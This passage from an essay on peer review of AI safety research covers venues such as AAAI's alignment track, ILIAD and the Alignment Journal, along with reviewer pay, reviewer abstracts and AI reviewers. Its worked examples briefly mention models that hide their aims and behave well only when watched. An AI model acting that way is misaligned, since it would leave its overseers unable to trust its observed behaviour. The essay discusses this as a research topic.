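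David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, thinks this is a mistake. In *Publish or perish*, he recalls safety researchers outside universities telling him that they could just talk to each other. He replied that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in alignment. He added that if they didn't know how to write a conference paper, they could learn or hire help. He suggested, half jokingly, that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and assess.

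Krueger also suggests a more cynical explanation, which is that researchers who don't publish face less competition, because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to them, and nobody with more experience is likely to criticize their work harshly. He stresses that he isn't accusing anyone of bad motives. Several commenters found this implausible, since anyone can read a public forum post for free, and a researcher who publishes only there risks losing credit for an idea. One suggested more simply that people exaggerate the downsides of academic publishing because it is boring and frustrating.

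The main objection in the comments to *Publish or perish* concerns time. Suppose that rewriting a post as a paper and taking it through review requires *t* months, in which the author could have done new research worth *r* per month to the field. If the extra readers and credibility are worth *B* to the field, publication pays off when

$$B>r\,t$$

One commenter argues that authors underestimate *B* because most of the benefit goes to other people. This standard public-goods argument also applies to *r*, since other people would benefit from the research the author would have done instead, so it doesn't show on its own that authors publish too little. The sceptic in the exchange thinks that aiming at machine learning conferences would cut the amount of useful research by half or more for some people and projects, especially if it changed what they chose to work on.

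That last possibility matters most for conceptual work. A researcher who wants a conference paper may drop a vague but important question for one with a benchmark. The sceptic also points out that academics already complain about colleagues who chase fashionable topics and exaggerate their results to get published. More pressure to publish could spread those habits to alignment research.

As evidence that papers aren't necessary, the same commenter describes writing about neuroscience and alignment for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper. The commenter believes that far more neuroscientists learned of these ideas through posts and direct contact than would have through journals. Researchers who had published in journals sometimes said the commenter might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to have read their work in detail. Another participant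 replied that few people contact strangers this actively, and that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without a publication record.

Field's survey casts some doubt on both routes, since most of the academics in it had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". Writers on alignment forums had discussed the idea for many years, but their posts had clearly not reached most of these researchers. Turner and colleagues had also published theorems on a closely related idea at NeurIPS in 2021, and most of the people Field contacted were NeurIPS authors, but a single conference paper among thousands is easy to miss too. Perhaps neither format does much to spread an unfamiliar idea unless somebody also explains it in talks and conversations.

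Krueger's supporters have a stronger argument about quality. One of them, who writes both papers and forum posts, says that some people who believe they are making progress would quickly learn from reviewers that their work repeats existing research or is incomplete. This is a danger for conceptual work because, without an experiment that could fail, authors may not notice a mistake for years. The same commenter recommended preprints as a compromise that brings many of the benefits without the burden of review. arXiv's new rule has largely removed that option for position papers in computer science.

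How useful a review is depends on who writes it. An optimisation expert could point out that statisticians proved a result similar to the test-set paper's long ago. But if the accounts of the ICML rejection are accurate, the reviewers mainly told Ngo and colleagues that their concerns were speculative. It was a blogger with no official role who told them which step of the argument failed and why.

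## Do specialist venues and expert reviewers fix the mismatch?

Conferences would probably get more criticism like the blogger's if they gave safety papers to reviewers who know the arguments, or asked general reviewers better questions. Since 2024, organisers have tried both, through a special conference track, a small volume of proceedings and a new journal. They don't appear to have compared any of these with ordinary review, so most of the evidence comes from their rules, their own accounts of what went wrong and a few published reviews.

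### New criteria at AAAI

AAAI's 2025 conference had a special track on AI alignment with its own review criteria. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* lists four, which AAAI (2025) kept unchanged for the 2026 conference. The table applies them to two invented papers from earlier sections. One is about training a small model to give fewer deceptive answers, and the other is an argument that a recognisable test can't detect a model that conceals its aims.

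| Criterion | Training method | Argument about tests |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is central to developing safe and secure AI aligned with human values | Deception qualifies, whichever kind the authors mean | Qualifies if the reviewer takes concealment seriously |
| The authors place their work within alignment research | They would have to discuss earlier work on deceptive models | The author would have to cite forum posts with the same argument |
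| The method, perspective or analysis is new | The training method is new | A new perspective counts, but this one may be old |
| The evaluation is good enough to prove the work's use for alignment | One test on one small model may not be enough | There is no experiment, though the argument may improve understanding |

The criterion on existing literature could reduce the mismatch most. Authors who discuss alignment research will probably come across Cotra's account, in which a model behaves well because its developers are watching. A general reviewer who reads their discussion will then learn of the concern.

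None of the four criteria mentions a threat model. The relevance criterion concerns the problem a paper addresses, so a paper on deception can meet it even if nothing in the experiment resembles the way deception would cause harm. The evaluation criterion comes closer, because a specialist may take it to cover whether the experiment matches the threat, but a general reviewer may only ask for more benchmarks.

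AAAI chose specialists to chair the track. The 2025 chairs included deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and two researchers from Anthropic. But submissions otherwise follow the main conference's procedure, and AAAI doesn't promise a separate pool of reviewers. If the usual software picks the reviewers, a deception specialist who has published only on robot control will be as hard to find as before. The track's topics also range from reward modelling to governance and public participation, so a reviewer who works on alignment may know little about deception.

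AAAI doesn't move papers between the alignment track and the main track, so authors have to choose one before submitting. A sound paper that reviewers consider marginal to alignment could therefore be rejected from the alignment track even though the main track might have accepted it.

The papers from the track's first year fill a 586-page volume, which AAAI published in April 2025. At eight or nine pages each, that would be about 65 to 73 papers, so the track attracted a fair amount of work. But AAAI doesn't give the number of submissions there, so we can't tell from the volume whether safety papers did better in this track than elsewhere.

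### Random reviewers at ILIAD

Even a venue run by and for alignment researchers can send papers to the wrong reviewers. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, in Berkeley in August 2024. Its organisers thought that conceptual and mathematical work on alignment lacked a good academic venue, so they published nine papers from the conference as a trial. They describe the trial frankly in *Proceedings of ILIAD*.

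The organisers randomly assigned reviews to the people who had submitted papers. Each wrote two, often on work outside their expertise. Publication took more than eight months, which the organisers call "silly". They were new to running reviews, had other priorities and found it hard to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good.

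If a share *q* of the submitters can judge a particular paper, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen reviewers can do so is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each paper got two reviewers drawn at random from the submitters, and a quarter of the submitters were qualified to review it, 56% of papers would get no qualified reviewer. These numbers are invented, but the qualified share may well be low, since an expert in decision theory can't necessarily check a paper on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. ICML's affinity scores, despite their faults, would probably have done better than a random draw.

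The second issue accompanied the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. The organisers planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. They also planned to pay for useful unsolicited reviews. They aimed to complete the whole process within two months.

ILIAD's sister project, the Alignment Journal, later reported that ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond in the discussion after the conference. The conference deadline may explain why the first reports were prompt, and the organisers had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the reviewers. So we can't tell from this trial whether payment made the reviews better or faster.

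### Choosing reviewers for one paper at a time

The founders of the Alignment Journal write that machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities and neglect conceptual understanding. They call the reviewing pool "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They also criticise the alternatives, saying that traditional journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature, workshops filter papers poorly, and forum posts seldom get deep expert review unless they are very popular.

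The founders have an obvious interest in this diagnosis, but the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which is outside AI safety, has made a similar complaint. It used to review papers like a conference, with one deadline a year, and announced in October 2026 that it would take submissions year-round. Its editors say that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, the assignments depend on "availability, not necessarily expertise". Under the new system, an editor who knows the topic has two weeks to find reviewers, and the target for the whole process is eight weeks.

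Continuous submission also avoids the trade-offs of maximising a total score over all papers, because an editor who handles one paper can invite the best specialist for it. That person may be busy, though, and the system is too new to have produced any results.

The Alignment Journal also lists papers publicly while they are under review, and anyone can nominate themselves or someone else as a reviewer. The editors then judge the nominee's expertise. This would help the deception specialist from the earlier example, who could see the paper's title and volunteer even without many relevant publications on their profile. This system is unusual, though *SciPost Physics* also lists its submissions and invites any researcher to send a report.

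Some people may volunteer for bad reasons, such as friendship with the authors or a strong opinion about the threat. The founders of the Alignment Journal think this bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers, and they intend to invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author. They also recognise that the public list could deter authors, because readers could work out which papers the journal never published.

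MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions. At about that time, its homepage showed four papers under review and none published. The journal had filled three of the nine reviewer places on those papers, and two of the papers had no reviewer. That may only mean that they had just arrived. But in a survey the journal cites, 75% of editors called finding reviewers the hardest part of their job.

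### Paying for expertise

The Alignment Journal expects to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One version of its proposed scale is

$$P=m(100+20L)+100w+300a$$

where *P* is the payment in dollars and *L* the number of pages without appendices. An excellent review has *m* = 2 and any other *m* = 1. The reviewer earns $100 for each of the *w* weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline. Finally, *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes a summary for readers and 0 otherwise. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

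The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable. At that price, reviewing ICML's 23,918 main-track papers in 2026 would have cost about $72 million, so a large conference is unlikely to copy the scheme. It could more easily pay one specialist to review each safety paper, which would cost $300,000 for 500 papers at $600 each.

Most people who work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute can't accept payment for reviewing, and neither can many foreign students on education visas. Government evaluators are among the people most likely to know whether a threat model is realistic, so losing them would matter. The journal intends to let reviewers direct their fee to charity instead, but its founders admit this is a much weaker incentive.

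They also foresee disputes over who deserves the higher rate, favouritism by editors, and outsiders who regard the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. They plan to change or drop the payments if the effects are bad.

### The reviewer abstract

At most journals, readers of an accepted paper never learn what the reviewers doubted. The Alignment Journal plans to publish each paper with a "reviewer abstract" next to the authors' own. One of the reviewers writes it to help readers decide whether to read the paper. ODYSSEY tried the format first and suggested that reviewers write 150 to 500 words covering, where appropriate, the paper's caveats, strengths, weaknesses, implications and relation to earlier work. It told them to describe deficiencies explicitly instead of just calling something weak.

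Daniel Herrmann wrote one for Demski's paper on updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory acts on the plan it would have chosen before learning its situation. Demski's own abstract describes the paper as a new attempt to prove that the theory would choose itself, and says earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions.

Herrmann thinks the more significant contribution may be a formal definition of a "fair" decision problem, one that penalises an agent only for its decisions. He explains that in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. He warns that these theorems also need strong assumptions, that readers who expect new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. He still recommends a careful reading to anyone interested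 in how to evaluate decision theories.

No score for originality could express all this, because the rating would have been low from a reader who wanted surprising theorems and high from one who wanted clearer concepts. Either reader can learn from Herrmann's abstract what to expect.

Another reviewer, Rif Saurous, wrote about a mathematical model in which general abilities appear abruptly once an AI system is large enough. The paper's abstract presents this as a result about a simplified predictor. Saurous adds that nothing in the model learns, that it leaves out the training process and the supply of data, and that it remains unclear which parameter values are reasonable. Readers who want to apply the result to real systems need to know these limits, and they would not have learned them from the acceptance decision alone.

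But none of the three examples that the journal has published discusses how a particular harm would come about, and ODYSSEY's instructions didn't ask for it. The papers were theoretical, so this may not have mattered much. For an experimental safety paper, the instructions could add a request to name the threat and the part of it that the experiment reproduces. A reviewer abstract for the invented training paper might then include this:

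> The method reduced deceptive answers on one test of one small model. The experiment did not check whether the model knew the correct answers, and it gave the model no aims to conceal.

This would make it easier for reviewers to choose between a 4 and a 2 on ICML's scale. They could accept the paper for what it shows, and the warning would stay attached to it.

Authors can withdraw their paper if they can't agree with the reviewers and editors on the wording of the reviewer abstract, and a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid that. ODYSSEY's organisers expected conflict over the wording and saw very little. Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract, so the public won't see when a reviewer dismisses a paper because of a misunderstanding.

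### Which papers the journal wants

In its post on scope and personnel, the Alignment Journal gives three main criteria: correctness, insight into intelligent systems, and value to at least some alignment researchers now. Its editors want claims whose importance doesn't depend on a particular model, dataset or benchmark. They accept impossibility results, formal definitions and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong".

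The argument about recognisable tests would be eligible here, although it might fail on insight if the editors considered it too obvious. The training paper would probably not reach a reviewer, because the editors decline "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance" without review. They do the same with benchmarks, and with attacks or defences that don't engage with theory. They welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced systems, but a paper that measures a dangerous tendency must also make some theoretical or conceptual advance.

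The re-tests of published defences might not fit the journal. The journal seeks refutations of published results, but an editor could say that an attack which merely breaks twelve defences teaches little theory. The journal is also currently unlikely to review work on governance, the effects of AI on society, or practical security.

The journal could therefore help the conceptual papers that fare worst when reviewers expect benchmark gains, but it leaves most experimental safety papers to the conferences. Like AAAI's criteria, the journal's don't mention threat models, although editors who know the field may ask about them anyway.

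### Can AI reviewers supply the missing knowledge?

A language model has been trained on far more text about AI risk than most reviewers have read. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review without a score or recommendation. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper and were all ready within a day. The Alignment Journal summarises the results in a post on AI tools.

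AAAI received 5,834 survey responses about the reviews. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with the biggest leads in finding technical errors, raising points nobody had considered and suggesting ways to improve presentation. Among the reviewers, 46.6% said the AI had caught something people would struggle to catch, 49.4% said it had missed something people would catch, and only 13.8% changed their evaluation because of it.

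The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. This is a serious limitation for safety papers, since a reviewer's view of the threat mostly affects the judgment of significance. It fits Jin's finding that AI reviewers could notice an unrealistic threat model but not judge how much it mattered. However, AAAI's results cover AI papers in general, and they measure people's opinions of the reviews, not the reviews' accuracy.

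Better agreement with human reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compared human and AI ratings of about 33 to 45 papers. The strongest models' ratings correlated with the human ratings about as well as the human ratings did with each other, although the results are preliminary and very uncertain. An AI reviewer that learned to match general reviewers of safety papers this closely would also reproduce their blind spots.

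AI may be more useful for improving what human reviewers write. At ICLR 2025, a program checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, rude language and objections already answered in the paper. It sent private suggestions to the reviewers, and 27% of those who received any revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Some of that preference may be for length, since the evaluators in Goldberg and colleagues' study readily favored padded reviews.

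Such a program could send a vague comment like "too speculative" back to the reviewer, with a request to name the step of the argument that fails.

Allen-Zhu and Xu propose using AI to arbitrate between authors and reviewers. They argue that current models can already do this, because following a dispute in which both sides explain themselves takes less ability than writing a full review. Their experiments used a real ICLR 2025 rejection. An arbitrator may be able to see that a reviewer has misread a paper, but it has no similar way to check who is right when the two sides disagree about how a future AI system will behave.

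The Alignment Journal is also developing a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers. Yang and colleagues got poor results with general-purpose models, which gives some reason to doubt that the tool will work well. The journal's task is easier in one respect, because an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion. Such a tool could also use blog posts like the deception specialist's in addition to publication lists. The founders call their first results promising but give no figures.

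### When specialists share the same assumptions

If only alignment researchers review alignment papers, they may approve weak work that rests on assumptions they all share. Specialists can also favour work on their own topic, as Li found among medical researchers. Expert reviewers don't always ask hard questions about realism either. At the leading security conferences, they seldom insisted on realistic costs for attacks.

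ILIAD's organisers report in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that academics complain that alignment researchers reinvent known results, neglect earlier literature and avoid the strongest criticism. The organisers see "substantial truth" in many of these complaints, as they do in alignment researchers' complaints about academia.

The group of people who run specialist venues is also small. Dylan Hadfield-Menell chaired AAAI's alignment track in both years and is one of the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors. Most of the journal's money comes from funds devoted to AI safety, and its stated aim is to address the challenge of designing a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. People who doubt that such an AI is possible probably won't volunteer to review for it. But the senior editors include a theoretical neuroscientist and a professor of electrical engineering, and the founders want to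 use many reviewers from neighbouring fields.

A mixed panel may avoid the worst errors of both groups. In the earlier model, general reviewers shared a bias of −1 against an unfamiliar threat, and their individual scores had a standard deviation of 2. Specialists had a standard deviation of 1 and a bias in favour, here called *b*. If *m* of three reviewers are specialists, the expected squared error of the average score is

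$$\left(\frac{mb-(3-m)}{3}\right)^2+\frac{m+4(3-m)}{9}$$

The first term is the bias left after the two groups partly cancel out, and the second is the random error.

| Panel | Error if *b* = 0.5 | Error if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three general reviewers | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| One specialist, two general reviewers | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Two specialists, one general reviewer | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Three specialists | 0.58 | 1.33 |

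Three specialists do best if their shared bias is small, but two specialists and one general reviewer do better once that bias exceeds about 0.58. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the bias of either group on safety papers. Under these assumptions, replacing one general reviewer with a specialist helps a lot, but replacing the last general reviewer could do harm.

The benefit depends on the groups having opposite biases and on the area chair averaging the scores. In a real discussion, low scores may count for more, as they did in the experiments where evaluators saw each other's scores. One sceptic could then block a paper that two specialists had rightly liked.

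*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the Alignment Journal, has a result that supports mixed panels in a different way. In its setting, AI agents vote on whether another agent may act, and each reviewing agent approves whatever benefits itself. If a person's interest is a weighted sum of the reviewing agents' interests, with no negative weights, then any action they all approve must also benefit the person, even if no single agent shares the person's goals.

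The same reasoning can apply to human reviewers. Suppose a safety paper's merit is the average of its scores for technical quality and threat-model relevance, where zero on each is the level that deserves acceptance. A paper with +1 for relevance and −2 for quality has a merit of −0.5. Two specialists who look only at relevance would accept it, but a panel would reject it if it also required approval from a general reviewer who checks the method. However, that panel would also reject a paper with +2 for quality and −0.5 for relevance, even though its merit is +0.75.

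An area chair can avoid some of these losses by asking each reviewer about what they know and weighting their scores differently. For the invented training paper, the training researcher could judge the comparison model and the statistics, and the deception specialist could judge whether the result bears on concealment. A third reviewer who knows the argument about concealment and rejects it would be most likely to notice if the other two had taken the threat for granted.
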